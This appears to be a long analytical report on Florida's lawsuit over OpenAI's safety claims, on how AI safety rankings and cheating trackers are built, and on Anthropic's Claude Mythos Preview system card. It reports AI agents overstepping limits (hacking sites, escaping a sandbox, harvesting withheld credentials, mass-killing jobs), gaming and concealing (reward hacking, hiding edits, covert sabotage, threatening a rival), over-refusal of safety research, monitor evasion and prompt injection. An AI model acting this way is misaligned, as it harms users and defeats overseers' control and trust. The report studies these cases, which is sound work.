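The medical study is more relevant because it measured what happened when members of the public used chatbots for health questions. But Florida misdescribes it in the complaint, saying that the AI misdiagnosed people as often as they would have misdiagnosed themselves. This overlooks that the control group used search engines and that users contributed to the errors. Florida also omits that chatbot users did worse than the control group at naming conditions, which would have helped its case. Only one of the three models tested was OpenAI's.

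The best evidence for the claim about teenagers is a 2025 test by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group. The test covered the same product, users and kind of harm as the claim. Researchers posed as teenagers and found that ChatGPT typically gave a brief warning and then detailed plans for drug use, extreme dieting or self-injury. It also wrote suicide notes for a fictional 13-year-old. The chief executive said the group's first reaction was that "there are no guardrails".

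The group published its results in August 2025, the month before OpenAI introduced parental controls. Florida doesn't date the LinkedIn post about keeping teenagers safe "by default". If OpenAI wrote it after changing the product, a test of the earlier version can't show that it was false. Florida's criticism of the newer controls is therefore more useful to its case. It alleges that the free version does not check users' ages, that parents receive alerts only if the family has chosen to link accounts, and that even then alerts come only in "limited situations". A protection that a family has to switch on is not a default, although OpenAI may have been referring to other protections that apply automatically. Florida also weakens its criticism by alleging, two paragraphs earlier, that ChatGPT has no ability to inform parents about their children's conversations, which contradicts its description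 of the alerts.

Much of the remaining research on teenagers is not specifically about ChatGPT. A Drexel University study that Florida cites as evidence of addiction analysed Reddit posts about AI companions, chatbots designed for friendship or romance. Another study, by the psychiatrist Andrew Clark, found that in 90% of cases chatbots supported a depressed teenager's plan to stay in her room for a month, but that figure combines results from several products. The complaint links these findings to ChatGPT with phrases such as "AI chatbots like ChatGPT". A four-week MIT study did test ChatGPT and found that people who used it more each day were lonelier, but loneliness may have caused the heavier use, since participants chose how long to use it.

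The deaths are harder to weigh as evidence against the marketing, because a single death does not disprove the claim that ChatGPT "helps keep teens safe", just as a fatal crash does not disprove the claim that seat belts help. But if the account by Raine's parents is accurate, ChatGPT's protections failed over many conversations with a boy whose distress was obvious, which is more serious than one bad answer. Florida also says OpenAI has admitted that the model Raine used was "overly supportive but disingenuous", but OpenAI was describing an update it released in late April 2025, after Raine had died. The university shooting is even weaker evidence against the marketing, because none of the statements Florida quotes promises that ChatGPT will resist people planning a crime.

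Some of the most relevant evidence counts against OpenAI's vague statements about its priorities. "Built with safety in mind" is a claim about how the company worked, and Florida makes detailed allegations about that. It alleges that OpenAI gave GPT-4o, the model Raine used, one week of safety evaluation instead of the months it required, to launch a day before Google released a competing model. Altman allegedly overruled staff who asked for more time. The team responsible for assessing catastrophic risks later admitted that its testing had been "squeezed". If Florida proves this, it could argue that "built with safety in mind" was false as well as vague, at least for that model.

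Other allegations about the company's priorities concern a different kind of safety. OpenAI promised a fifth of its computing power to a "superalignment" team that was meant to work out how to stop a future AI from turning against humanity. According to the complaint, the team received 1% to 2%, much of it on old hardware. This would contradict a claim that safety is central to OpenAI's mission, but the team was not working on teenagers' conversations with ChatGPT. The allegation could give a parent good reason to doubt OpenAI's commitment to preventing extinction, but it doesn't establish whether the chatbot is suitable for a child.

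Florida also uses OpenAI's technical documents against it. In its 2023 report on GPT-4, the company acknowledged that the model might respond to unsafe requests by "giving advice on committing crimes". Florida treats this as proof that OpenAI knew about the danger. But the report also disclosed the danger publicly, which is hard to reconcile with the charge of "concealing serious risks" in *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*, from the Florida Attorney General's Office. The disclosure would not necessarily protect OpenAI under deception law, because few parents read technical reports.

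### The injunction request and a third meaning of "safe"

Florida had tried to avoid a federal court by stating that it was suing only under state law, but OpenAI moved the case to one from the state court in Highlands County. One issue was the federal law on children's online privacy, which Florida alleges OpenAI broke by collecting data from children under 13 without their parents' consent. In July Florida called the company's arguments for the move "frivolous" and "preposterous" and accused it of trying to delay the case, according to Mealey's *Florida Says Negligence Suit Belongs In State Court And OpenAI Knows It* (2026).

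A federal judge sent the case back to state court in September. According to Mealey's *Judge Sends Florida's Suit Against OpenAI Back To State Court* (2026), the judge found that a state consumer claim does not become a federal case merely by relying on a breach of federal law, and that federal law has not completely displaced Florida's claims. The ruling did not address whether OpenAI had misled anyone.

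On 28 September Florida asked the state court for a temporary injunction, an order that would restrict OpenAI before any trial. Stan (2026) reports in *Stop calling it safe* that the state wants to stop the company from developing new models without independent safeguards and to bar minors in Florida from using ChatGPT. It also wants OpenAI to stop misrepresenting ChatGPT's "safety, reliability and accuracy", limit the chatbot's human-like language, and stop it from prolonging conversations to keep people engaged. "Stop calling it safe," Uthmeier said in a video announcing the request.

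Much of the new evidence was about AI agents, which carry out tasks on computers with little supervision. Florida cited incidents in which OpenAI's agents went beyond their limits, including a breach of the AI company Hugging Face, attempted hacks of US government websites and unauthorized access to an Australian health department site. It also relied on an Axios report that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents of problematic model behaviour. *Florida asks for order to halt ChatGPT development* (Walker and Lotz, 2026) reports that most of the incidents investigated so far are not known to have caused real-world harm.

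The June complaint mentioned the risk of AI escaping human control, mainly when describing Altman's past statements and the superalignment team. The injunction request made this risk central. "Safe" now had to cover whether ChatGPT gives accurate answers, whether it protects vulnerable users, and whether OpenAI's agents stay within the limits people set. The last is closer to alignment, though an agent without dangerous goals can still break a limit through poor judgement or because its task was badly specified.

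These incidents don't contradict OpenAI's message to parents. An agent that breaks into a server while working on a task is a serious problem, but it is not evidence about how ChatGPT answers a teenager. Sutton (2026), in *Florida Attorney General seeks emergency order to restrict ChatGPT*, nonetheless combines the two issues. The headline refers to harm to minors, while the summary describes agents hacking servers and government websites. Florida can reply that a company unable to control its agents deserves less trust when it gives assurances about its chatbot. That is a reasonable point about OpenAI's credibility, but it does not establish that a particular statement about teenagers was false.

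The requested remedies also address different problems. Stopping the development of new models would not protect teenagers who use the current one, and an agent could still hack a government website if teenagers were removed from ChatGPT. The court could grant either remedy without the other. An order to stop misrepresenting "safety" would be hard to follow unless the judge listed the kinds of claim it covered, as the order against Evolv did.

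The state argues that its request is unusual because OpenAI has publicly endorsed it. Citing the company's calls for slower AI development, the state wrote in its motion, "They have asked the government to tie them to the mast." OpenAI had recently paused training of its most capable models until it had more safeguards and "alignment improvements". But supporting rules for the whole industry is different from accepting a court order that would hold back one company while its competitors continue. Florida also relied heavily on incidents that OpenAI itself had disclosed, and other developers may conclude that it is safer to disclose less.

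The court does not appear to have ruled on the request as of early December 2026.

### OpenAI's defence and the prospects of the suit

When Florida first sued, OpenAI acknowledged that pointing to its work "will not bring a child back" but said it was committed to getting this right, according to Law360's *Florida AG Sues OpenAI, Says ChatGPT Is Aiding Violence*. When Florida requested an injunction, OpenAI said that safe development "starts with what companies like ours do ourselves", and its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, added that it would work with Florida on policies for the entire AI industry, "not just one company". OpenAI did not address in either statement whether its marketing was accurate.

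In the state's case, OpenAI's publicly reported arguments have been about which court should hear it. Its position on responsibility for harm is clearer from private lawsuits over the university shooting. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that, in one of these, OpenAI told a federal court that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to give a warning that could have prevented the attack. OpenAI has also relied on the First Amendment. Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* reports that the widow of a man who died in the shooting has replied that free speech does not shield the company's conduct.

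These defences could help OpenAI against Florida's counts on negligence and failure to warn. They are much less useful against the deception count, because a company can mislead customers about a product without foreseeing any particular crime, and the First Amendment does not protect misleading advertising. OpenAI's best argument on that count is probably that "built with safety in mind" and "core to our mission" are puffery. The statement about teenagers would be harder to dismiss as puffery, because it is a claim that the protection is on by default for a specific group of users.

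The consumer protection counts look easier to win than the fraud count. Under the state's act, a court can penalize OpenAI up to $10,000 per violation if it should have known that its conduct was deceptive. Fraud usually requires more than carelessness, and it requires that someone relied on the false statement. Florida alleges that consumers relied on OpenAI's assurances but does not identify anyone who read them. A lack of reliance defeated the misrepresentation claim in the Tesla crash case. The fraud count also restates "helps keep teens safe by default" as a claim that ChatGPT "is safe for teenagers", which is easier to disprove but is not what OpenAI wrote.

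In *Why Regulate Chatbots?*, an article for the American Enterprise Institute think tank, Calvert (2026) expects the suit to matter whether Florida wins or loses. Calvert thinks it probably gives other plaintiffs a "playbook" and shows lawmakers which chatbot features they might want to ban. Texas sued OpenAI and Altman in October under its own consumer protection laws. Law360's headline, *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims*, presents the case as a dispute over what OpenAI said about safety, but the allegations the article summarizes are that ChatGPT often gives harmful advice and is addictive to children.

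## Rankings of model safety by refusal and toxicity scores

Most public rankings of model safety measure only content moderation or misuse resistance, but their publishers usually call the result a safety score. Giving each model a number, and not just a word, may therefore not prevent disputes like the one between Florida and OpenAI.

### How such a ranking is made

Contreras (2025), in *Automated Safety Evaluations Across 20 Large Language Models*, gives an unusually full account of the procedure. Contreras drew up ten short policies on subjects such as hate speech, self-harm, copyright and impersonation. Software then turned each policy into 25 prompts meant to tempt a model into breaking it. In May and June 2025, 20 commercial models answered all 250 prompts, and a judge, itself an AI model, marked each of the 5,000 answers safe or unsafe. A model's score in a category is the share of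 its answers that passed, and its overall score is the plain average of the ten categories:

*S* = (*s*₁ + *s*₂ + … + *s*₁₀) / 10

A second AI system then checked for prompts on which the judge had been inconsistent, and Contreras dropped 24, leaving 226. One dropped prompt asked for the exact text of *War and Peace*, which has long been out of copyright. Another asked how to make self-inflicted cuts heal faster, a question a nurse would presumably answer. A person who could not see the judge's marks then rated 226 of the remaining answers and agreed with the judge on 93% of them.

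Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5 came first with 86.2%, just ahead of Claude Sonnet 4 with 86.0%, and Cohere's Command R came last with 52.4%. No category had more than 25 prompts, so each answer was worth at least 0.4 points of the overall score, and one different mark would have reversed the top two. A judge whose marks differ from a human's 7% of the time would mark about 16 of each model's 226 answers differently.

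Contreras found no statistically significant difference between any two models, even the first and the last, and attributed this to the small sample. The statistical test is probably also part of the reason. It treated differences between categories as random noise, although every model faced the same ten categories, and nearly all did well on misinformation and badly on impersonation. Comparing the models category by category removes that noise and, on the published figures, would separate the top of the table from the bottom, but not the first six models, which are about three points apart. A buyer can therefore learn something from the ranking, but much less than its 20 numbered places suggest.

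The unweighted average also hides large differences between categories and gives song lyrics the same weight as self-harm. Across all the models, the mean score was 95.7% for misinformation and 24.3% for privacy and impersonation. Claude Haiku 3.5 passed only 45.5% of the privacy and impersonation prompts, while Command R, in last place, scored 90.9% on misinformation.

Even the category scores are easy to misread as measures of reliability. The sample prompts for misinformation are about a flat Earth and a staged moon landing, and a model that handles those correctly may still invent a court case. The policy on professional advice requires a disclaimer, so the judge could fail a correct answer about a medicine for lacking one.

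Contreras's company sells the testing software, which gives it an interest in showing that models need testing. It has also kept most of the prompts secret, which stops developers from training their models on them but prevents outsiders from judging their quality.

### Refusals, over-refusals and successful attacks

Three ratios appear in most of these rankings:

- refusal rate = prompts the model declines ÷ prompts it receives
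- over-refusal rate = harmless prompts it declines ÷ harmless prompts it receives
- attack success rate = attempts that draw out the harmful answer ÷ attempts made

A toxicity score usually works in the same way, as the share of answers that a judge finds offensive.

Contreras counted refusals as safe and did not test separately for over-refusal, so a program that replied "I can't help with that" to every message would have ranked first with a score of 100%.

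Attack success rates depend heavily on how many attempts the attacker gets. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models, pays members of the public to try to break them. According to its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a contest that ended on 27 November 2026 covered 24 models. Attacks succeeded least often against OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra (0.3% of attempts) and most often against Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL (11.4%). If each attempt had the same independent chance *p* of success, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts works would be 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. Over 15 attempts, that would be about 4% for GPT-6.1 Terra and 84% for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL.

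Real attempts aren't independent, because people learn from their failures and a model that resists one trick may resist similar ones. But repetition still has a large effect. Another Gray Swan test covers prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material an AI agent reads. East Money (2026), a Chinese financial news site, reports that the chance of hijacking the same Nemotron model was 94.3% across 15 different attacks. A buyer could see both 11% and 94% described as the success rate of attacks on this model.

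### Whether safety scores measure general capability

In *Safetywashing: Do AI Safety Benchmarks Actually Measure Safety Progress?*, which shares its main title with Scholl's post, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) asked a more basic question, whether models do well on safety tests simply because they are better in general. If so, safety-washing would be easy, since a larger model would automatically score as safer.

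They first collected the scores of several dozen models on 12 tests of knowledge and reasoning, including school mathematics and medical exam questions. They arranged these in a table *B*, with a row for each model and a column for each test, and rescaled every column to have mean 0 and variance 1.

Next they reduced each row to a single number by principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combination of columns on which the models differ most. The capability score of model *i* is the *i*th entry of *B* · PC₁, where PC₁ is the list of weights. For the 26 chat models, this score captured about 71% of the variation in the table. Llama 3 70B, a strong open model at the time, scored 4.58, and a very small Qwen model scored −7.56.

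Finally, they reversed the scale of each safety test where necessary, so that a higher score meant safer, and calculated the Spearman correlation between the models' scores on that test and their capability scores. This measure compares the order of the models on the two scales, and is 100% if the orders are identical, around zero if they are unrelated, and negative if more capable models tend to do worse on safety. For comparison, the mathematics sections of the SAT and the ACT, two American college admission tests, correlate at 81.5%. The capability tests correlated with one another at 67.5% on average. Ren and colleagues called correlations below 40% low.

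Scores on two tests that researchers used to measure "alignment" with human preferences were correlated with capability. The correlation was 78.7% for MT-Bench, a set of 80 questions whose answers a language model grades, and 62.1% for Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two anonymous answers. This is to be expected, because people prefer capable assistants. A model can rise in Chatbot Arena by writing better code, so an "alignment" score of this kind is almost no evidence of whether the model has dangerous goals.

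About half of the safety tests correlated highly with capability, according to *the bitter lesson for ai safety research*, the team's summary of the study. These included tests of truthfulness and of resistance to a fixed set of adversarial inputs. Tests of bias and of resistance to attacks that adapt to the model had fairly low correlations. Two kinds of test correlated negatively with capability, because more capable models were more sycophantic and knew more that could help someone build a weapon.

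Whatever their other flaws, jailbreak rankings don't seem to mainly measure capability, so the charge of safety-washing is much weaker against them than against tests of truthfulness or human preference. According to the summary, resistance to jailbreaks isn't strongly correlated with capability. Contreras's table, which mostly measures content moderation, seems to fit this pattern. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored higher than the more capable Gemini 2.5 Pro, and Amazon's Nova Lite scored higher than Nova Pro, though the gaps were small.

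A safety test can still be useful if its scores correlate highly with general capability. If a chatbot gives fewer wrong answers about medicines, patients are safer whether the improvement came from safety research or from a bigger model. The source of the improvement matters more to research funders, who don't want to spend a safety budget on progress that would have happened anyway. It also matters when a company claims credit for its safety work.

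A reader of the summary pointed out that a correlation between test scores and capability doesn't by itself show whether a company could use the test for safety-washing. If every model scores between 97% and 98%, their ranking may match their capability perfectly, but no company would advertise so small a difference. It also matters how much scores rise as models become more capable.

These results describe models from 2024 and earlier, and the team warned that the correlations could change. Truthfulness scores had become more correlated with capability as models improved. The team expected sycophancy to follow the same pattern, which would mean that stronger models eventually flatter less.

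Much of the later work concerns agents. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a synthesis of research on how agents fail, concludes that improvements in capability and safety are only partly correlated. It also reports that training aimed at safe behaviour made agents much less vulnerable than greater capability alone would have. This suggests that safety work can have an effect of its own and that a good test can detect it.

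Tests of agent safety often give conflicting results. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026), an audit of such tests, describes an earlier check of 12 models on four of them, which found little agreement among the results. A company could therefore make its model look safer by choosing the test on which it scored best, without improving the model.

Greater capability can also make a model more dangerous. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* gives the example that GPT-5 may count as less safe than GPT-2, a primitive model from 2019, because GPT-5 could help design a weapon and GPT-2 could not, even if it never refused. A refusal rate would not capture this difference because it measures whether a model tries to help, not whether its help is useful.

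### Test prompts full of warning words

*Intent Laundering* (2026) found that openly suspicious words and phrases were unusually common in AdvBench and HarmBench, two collections of harmful requests that researchers use to test models. People with bad intentions rarely write "commit identity theft" when asking for help with it, and the study argues that even unskilled ones know to avoid such wording. It concludes that the requests in these collections lack the careful crafting and hidden purpose of real attacks.

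This matters if models react to the words in a prompt rather than its purpose. *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics* (2026) provides some evidence that they do. It tested guard models, which screen prompts for attacks, on harmless prompts containing words that often appear in attacks. When the researchers deleted only those words, refusals fell sharply.

The same reliance on suspicious vocabulary would inflate scores on AdvBench and HarmBench. A model that relied on it would refuse most of their prompts, but do worse when someone asked for the same thing in ordinary language. The evidence for this is indirect, because the deletion experiment used harmless prompts and tested filters, not complete chatbots. Still, a high refusal rate on these benchmarks is best read as evidence only of how a model handles blunt requests.

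The study also found that models trained against attacks became worse at answering prompts that contained several unrelated, harmless questions. The original models kept answering after the first question, while the trained models answered far fewer of the later ones. A ranking that counted only successful attacks would have shown the training only as an improvement.

### Gray Swan's tracker of cheating agents

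Refusal and toxicity tests examine what a model says. Gray Swan's tracker, launched on 1 December 2026, also examines what agents do. It reports results for 17 benchmarks separately. The benchmark that got the most press coverage measures reward hacking, in which an agent earns a good score through a shortcut without properly doing the job.

*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a test that put each model through 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five runs of each variant. In one run, an agent had to free up space in a shared store of software files. It deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using, then finished without reporting the deletion.

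OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least, in 0.8% of runs. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 both cheated in 4.1%, Google's Gemini 4 models in 8.0% to 19.5%, xAI's Grok 4.7 in 50.9%, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. These estimates are rough. The confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, so its exact rank among the leaders is uncertain, but uncertainty of that size could not explain the gap between the top and bottom models.

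It is less clear which property the test measures. An agent that tampers with its own scoring isn't doing what its user intended, so cheating is evidence of misalignment in the everyday sense. Zico Kolter, a co-founder of Gray Swan, presented the test in those terms, saying that people want to know there is "reasonable alignment in there by default". Cheating is also a failure of reliability, because the job doesn't get done. Gray Swan classifies the test under "loss of control", one of its categories of catastrophic risk. Loss of control is much more serious than a deleted file, which might only show that the agent was careless about other people's work.

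*A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) takes its headline from someone who thinks the connection is real. Some evidence supports this. Faisal cites research that Anthropic published in August, in which models that learned to cheat during training went on to more serious misbehaviour. The OpenAI agents that breached Hugging Face had escaped from a cybersecurity test, and some of them looked for ways to deceive its automatic scorer. So cheating can lead to real harm, but a model that cheats in 4.1% of runs isn't necessarily five times as dangerous as one that cheats in 0.8%.

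The order of the models also changes with the test. OpenAI and Anthropic took the first seven places for cheating. On prompt injection, East Money reports, the best results came from two Google models, Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Carbon, which attackers hijacked 2.3% and 2.5% of the time. Naming one model "safest" would not help most firms much, because a firm whose agent reads email from strangers should probably care more about prompt injection, while a firm whose agent works on its own code may care more about cheating.

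Reported cheating rates also vary widely between audits. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) compares three audits of the cybersecurity benchmark Cybench. One found cheating in 0.3% of all logs, another in 3.4% of successful runs, and Kouremetis's own, which covered 22 models, in 37.1% of successful runs. Some of the difference comes from what each audit counted. In Kouremetis's audit, models passed 41.5% of the tasks on average, but only 26.1% without cheating. Passes obtained by cheating therefore made up about 15% of all runs and 37% of successful ones, and a writer could fairly call either figure the cheating rate.

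Instructions also affect how often models cheat. When Kouremetis forbade cheating and warned that it would mean automatic failure, the tendency to cheat fell from 33.0% to 8.5%, although four models cheated more. A tracker that used stricter instructions would presumably report lower rates for most models. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Britain's AI Security Institute found cheating by all five models it tested on cybersecurity tasks. The headline is accurate, but it would be true whether a model cheated in one run out of a thousand or in half of them.

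Gray Swan says it pays for its public tests itself and has a written policy on conflicts of interest. It also sells private tests to AI developers and is working with Nvidia, whose models it ranks, on 12 more benchmarks. These ties don't mean the results are biased, and Nvidia's model did very badly on prompt injection. But the FTC's case against Evolv suggests that a developer that cites the tracker as independent evidence should mention any business it does with Gray Swan.

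### How two models can swap places

Suppose that two invented models, A and B, take three tests:

| Measure | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses harmful requests | 98% | 94% |
| Answers harmless requests | 80% | 97% |
| Finishes agent tasks without cheating | 85% | 98% |
| Average of harmful and harmless requests | 89% | 95.5% |
| Average of harmful requests and agent tasks | 91.5% | 96% |

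A ranking based only on harmful requests puts A first. Adding either over-refusal or agents' conduct puts B first, although neither model has changed.

The averages give harmful and harmless requests equal weight, but harmful requests are rare in ordinary use, so the averages don't prove that B is the better choice. Suppose a company receives 10,000 requests, of which 100 are harmful. Model A answers 2 of the harmful requests and refuses 1,980 of the harmless ones. Model B answers 6 harmful requests and refuses 297 harmless ones. Choosing B means four more harmful answers and 1,683 fewer needless refusals, or about 421 refusals avoided for each extra harmful answer.

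If the harmful answers are rude jokes, most companies would choose B. If they are usable instructions for a chemical weapon, A is clearly better, and even two such answers are too many. The percentages are the same in both cases, so nobody can use a formula to pick the safer model without knowing what the harm is and how bad it would be.

### The case for narrow scores

Such scores are still worth publishing because they are quick to produce and every model gets the same questions. Contreras collected 5,000 answers from 20 models in less than three weeks. A study with real users, like that of Bean and colleagues, can take so long that developers release newer models before it is published. A developer can run a fixed set of prompts on every new version and find out within hours whether an update has made the model worse.

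A narrow score can also be what a buyer needs. In Contreras's test, scores on self-harm ranged from 50% to 100%. A charity choosing a chatbot for teenagers should want to know that, even if the test doesn't measure whether the chatbot invents facts or has hidden goals.

Critics of these tests generally accept that they are useful. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) says that fixed tests miss harms that develop over long conversations, and that a model may deliberately underperform on them to hide what it can do. It proposes measuring how much more harm a person can do with a model's help, but it also says that fixed tests can provide valuable insights. The proposed measurement would be much harder to repeat for every release. *Beyond the Leaderboard* notes that several of the most-cited agent benchmarks needed substantial correction after independent checks, and takes the checking as a sign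 that the field is maturing. Such errors can at least be found, because a benchmark score is a definite claim.

The defence depends on how the score is labelled. Gray Swan describes its cheating figure as the "share of runs in which the agent cheated, mean of 25 scenarios", which is short enough to fit in an advertisement and hard to misunderstand. Faisal repeats the figures accurately and warns that a low cheating score is "no safety certificate". Contreras's overall "safety score" is harder to label honestly because it averages ten different things. Contreras also publishes the ten separate scores, which would serve most readers better.

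## The Claude Mythos Preview system card: best aligned and most risky

A system card can contain hundreds of separate results, but most readers will remember only its overall conclusion. The conclusion of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, published in April 2026, sounds contradictory. The card calls the model "the best-aligned model that we have released to date by a significant margin", and two sentences later says it probably poses "the greatest alignment-related risk of any model we have released to date".

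Anthropic did not release the model to the public, mainly because it was very good at finding and exploiting flaws in software and criminals could have misused it. Anthropic gave access only to organizations that maintain important software, through a programme called Project Glasswing, and restricted them to cybersecurity work. The risk of misuse is separate from the alignment-related risk, which is that the model itself will do something harmful while working for people who mean no harm.

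### How both statements can be true

Anthropic explains the apparent contradiction by comparing two mountain guides. A seasoned guide may be more careful than a novice and still put clients in greater danger, because people hire the seasoned guide for harder climbs in more remote places. Similarly, a more capable model can do more damage when it misbehaves. Its work is also harder for a casual observer to follow, and people supervise it less because it can do useful work on its own.

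Anthropic wrote that Claude Mythos Preview had reached "unprecedented levels of reliability and alignment", and that staff therefore used it widely, often with more access and less human involvement than earlier models had. Staff in the hypothetical office similarly checked fewer answers once their chatbot improved.

A simple formula shows how the two statements fit together. The expected harm from a model's bad actions is

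*H* = *r* × *n* × *s*

where *r* is the rate of bad actions per task, *n* is the number of tasks, and so of opportunities to misbehave, and *s* is the average severity of a bad action. Better alignment lowers *r*, but *H* still rises if *n* and *s* together grow by more than *r* falls. Anthropic did not publish figures of this kind, so the ones below are invented:

| | Older model | Newer model |
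|---|---|---|
| Bad actions per 100,000 tasks | 10 | 5 |
| Tasks | 100,000 | 300,000 |
| Expected bad actions | 10 | 15 |
| Average damage per bad action | $1,000 | $5,000 |
| Expected harm | $10,000 | $75,000 |

The newer model misbehaves half as often per task as the older one, but its total expected harm is seven and a half times as high. This is only partly because it is used more, since its expected harm per task is also two and a half times as high. It would have to misbehave one-fifteenth as often per task as the older model to cause no more total expected harm.

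Risk also depends on safeguards outside the model. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), a companion report on the same model, separates the risk that the model attempts something harmful from the risk that the attempt succeeds despite monitoring and security. Suppose that monitors stopped half of the older model's bad actions and 90% of the newer model's. Expected harm would then be $5,000 for the older model and $7,500 for the newer one. The better monitoring would offset most but not all of the increase, which is roughly what Anthropic means when it calls the overall risk "very low, but higher than for previous models".

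It is uncertain how much the real monitoring helps. A staff member from METR, an independent evaluator, spent three weeks trying to defeat Anthropic's automated monitors, and the best human-devised strategy got past them almost every time. Anthropic thinks the model is unlikely to exploit such weaknesses unless someone tells it about them. The formula is also limited, because average severity is a poor guide when one rare disaster could outweigh all the ordinary accidents.

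### What "best aligned" rests on

Much of the evidence for the first statement comes from an automated audit. An AI model playing the part of an investigator worked through about 1,150 scenarios, trying to draw out bad behaviour, and a judge model scored the results on several dozen measures. Anthropic ran the scenarios once with Claude Opus 4.6, the previous flagship, as investigator and judge, and once with Mythos Preview in both roles. It found no sign that either model favoured itself. Other tests covered narrower subjects:

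| What the test measured | Mythos Preview compared with Claude Opus 4.6 | Property |
|---|---|---|
| Helping people with harmful requests | Less than half the rate | Misuse resistance |
| Deceptive behaviour on its own initiative | Less than half the rate | Alignment |
| Destructive actions in a simulated computer system | 0.3% of the time, the lowest of any model tested | Alignment |
| Cheating on impossible coding tasks | Slightly lower rate | Alignment and reliability |
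| Obscure factual questions (right answers minus wrong ones) | Higher score | Reliability |
| Refusing to help with AI safety research | 18%, up from 12% | Over-refusal |
| Continuing sabotage that a transcript shows it has already begun | 12% for an early version and 7% for a later one, up from 3% | Alignment |

Anthropic reports all of these in its alignment assessment, along with the model's warmth, humour and creative writing. Its main measure, "misaligned behavior", covers both helping people with misuse and taking harmful actions unprompted. "Best aligned" therefore partly means the model is better at refusing bad requests. Anthropic makes the strict claim separately, saying it believes the model has no "significant coherent misaligned goals".

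The sabotage result is the clearest exception to the good scores. An outside partner showed the model a transcript in which it seemed to have already started undermining AI safety research, and recorded whether it continued. When Mythos Preview continued the sabotage, its reasoning and its visible output disagreed in 65% of cases, compared with 5% for Opus 4.6, which suggests that it was acting covertly. The partner warned that a model might never meet such a situation in real use, because it would first have to start the sabotage itself, which Mythos Preview never did in the partner's tests.

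Andon Labs, which tests AI agents in simulated businesses, found another exception. It had an early version of Mythos Preview run a vending machine in competition with other Claude models, and told them all that only the most profitable would keep operating. The model made a competitor dependent on it for supplies, then threatened to cut off those supplies to dictate the competitor's prices. Anthropic regretted being unable to give Andon Labs the final version, which it expected to behave at least modestly better but had not tested in a comparable setting.

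These exceptions don't refute the claim that the model was the best aligned on "essentially every dimension we can measure", but they show how much the claim depends on the word "essentially". Readers also can't tell from the scores whether the model was aligned enough, because Anthropic mostly compared it with its own earlier models. An early version of Mythos Preview performed best or close to best on a public version of the audit that also covered other companies' models.

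### Reckless actions by earlier versions

Anthropic saw a few dozen significant incidents when its staff used the model. Nearly all of them, including the most severe, involved earlier versions.

In the best-known incident, a simulated user in a test told the model to try to escape from a secured computer and send a message to the researcher in charge. The model found a way to reach the wider internet from the machine, which was meant to reach only a few services, and sent the researcher an unexpected email. Without being asked, it then posted details of its method on several obscure but public websites. It did not gain access to its own weights, which it would have needed to run independently of Anthropic.

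Other incidents happened during ordinary work. A researcher asked the model to stop one evaluation job, and it shut down every similar job that anyone at the company was running, despite specific warnings to be careful. It publicly posted one user's code, which the user had wanted to keep internal. It also searched computers' memory for passwords and other credentials that Anthropic had deliberately withheld, and sometimes found them.

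In a few cases the model tried to hide what it had done. It once came across the exact answer to an estimation question by a prohibited method, then reasoned that its final answer should not be suspiciously accurate. Another time it found a way to edit files without permission and took steps to keep the edits out of the change history. Anthropic put the rate of such concealment below 0.001% of interactions and found no clear case in the final version.

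Anthropic is fairly confident that early versions of the model were trying to finish their tasks by unacceptable means and had no hidden goal. If so, they were aligned in the strict sense, because they had no dangerous goals of their own. They were still misaligned in the everyday sense, because they did things their users did not want. Some of this behavior went beyond carelessness. When researchers examined the model's internal activity during the attempts at concealment, they found patterns associated with strategic manipulation and avoiding suspicion. Anthropic concluded that these versions were aware that their actions were deceptive.

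The card is less clear about whether worse alignment contributed to the incidents. Anthropic writes that even the early versions were less prone to unwanted actions than Opus 4.6, and that the extra risk generally came from greater capability and new uses. Elsewhere it says that "incrementally worse behavior" in the early versions also contributed to the increase in incidents, "to a lesser extent". The two passages agree if "worse" means worse than the final version. But if it means worse than Opus 4.6, then *r* rose along with *n* and *s*, and the comparison with the mountain guide explains only part of the increase.

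### Why a good test result may not carry over to use

Anthropic spent 24 hours testing an early version of the model for signs that it might damage the company's own systems before giving staff wide access. The reviewers found no evidence of coherent misaligned goals and recommended going ahead. The most worrying behaviour appeared only afterwards, during monitored use. This is the card's best evidence that a model can pass an alignment test and still do things its developer finds alarming.

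Anthropic gives several reasons for the failure. The worst behaviour tended to occur in long sessions on networked computers, and such sessions are hard for an automated investigator to simulate. The short deadline also encouraged reviewers to look for blatant problems. Finally, the behaviour was rare. If a model misbehaves once in 100,000 interactions, a random sample of 2,300 has only about a 2% chance of including at least one case. An audit can do better than a random sample by targeting situations likely to cause trouble, but only if its designers have thought of the right ones.

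Anthropic has also tested its auditors by giving them models that researchers had deliberately made misaligned. The auditors succeeded in the first three exercises and failed in the fourth. The model in that exercise inserted bugs into code only after working through several sessions with the same memory file, and the audit never reproduced those conditions. Anthropic's monitoring system did detect the behaviour.

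Another problem is that models can often tell when someone is testing them. Anthropic's researchers looked for signs that Mythos Preview suspected a test without saying so, using a tool that translates a model's internal activity into ordinary language. In one scenario, a simulated customer of a credit union hinted at suicidal thoughts. The model responded with gentle concern and mentioned crisis lines, and its written reasoning treated the customer as a real person in distress. But according to the tool, its internal activity represented the conversation as a safety test.

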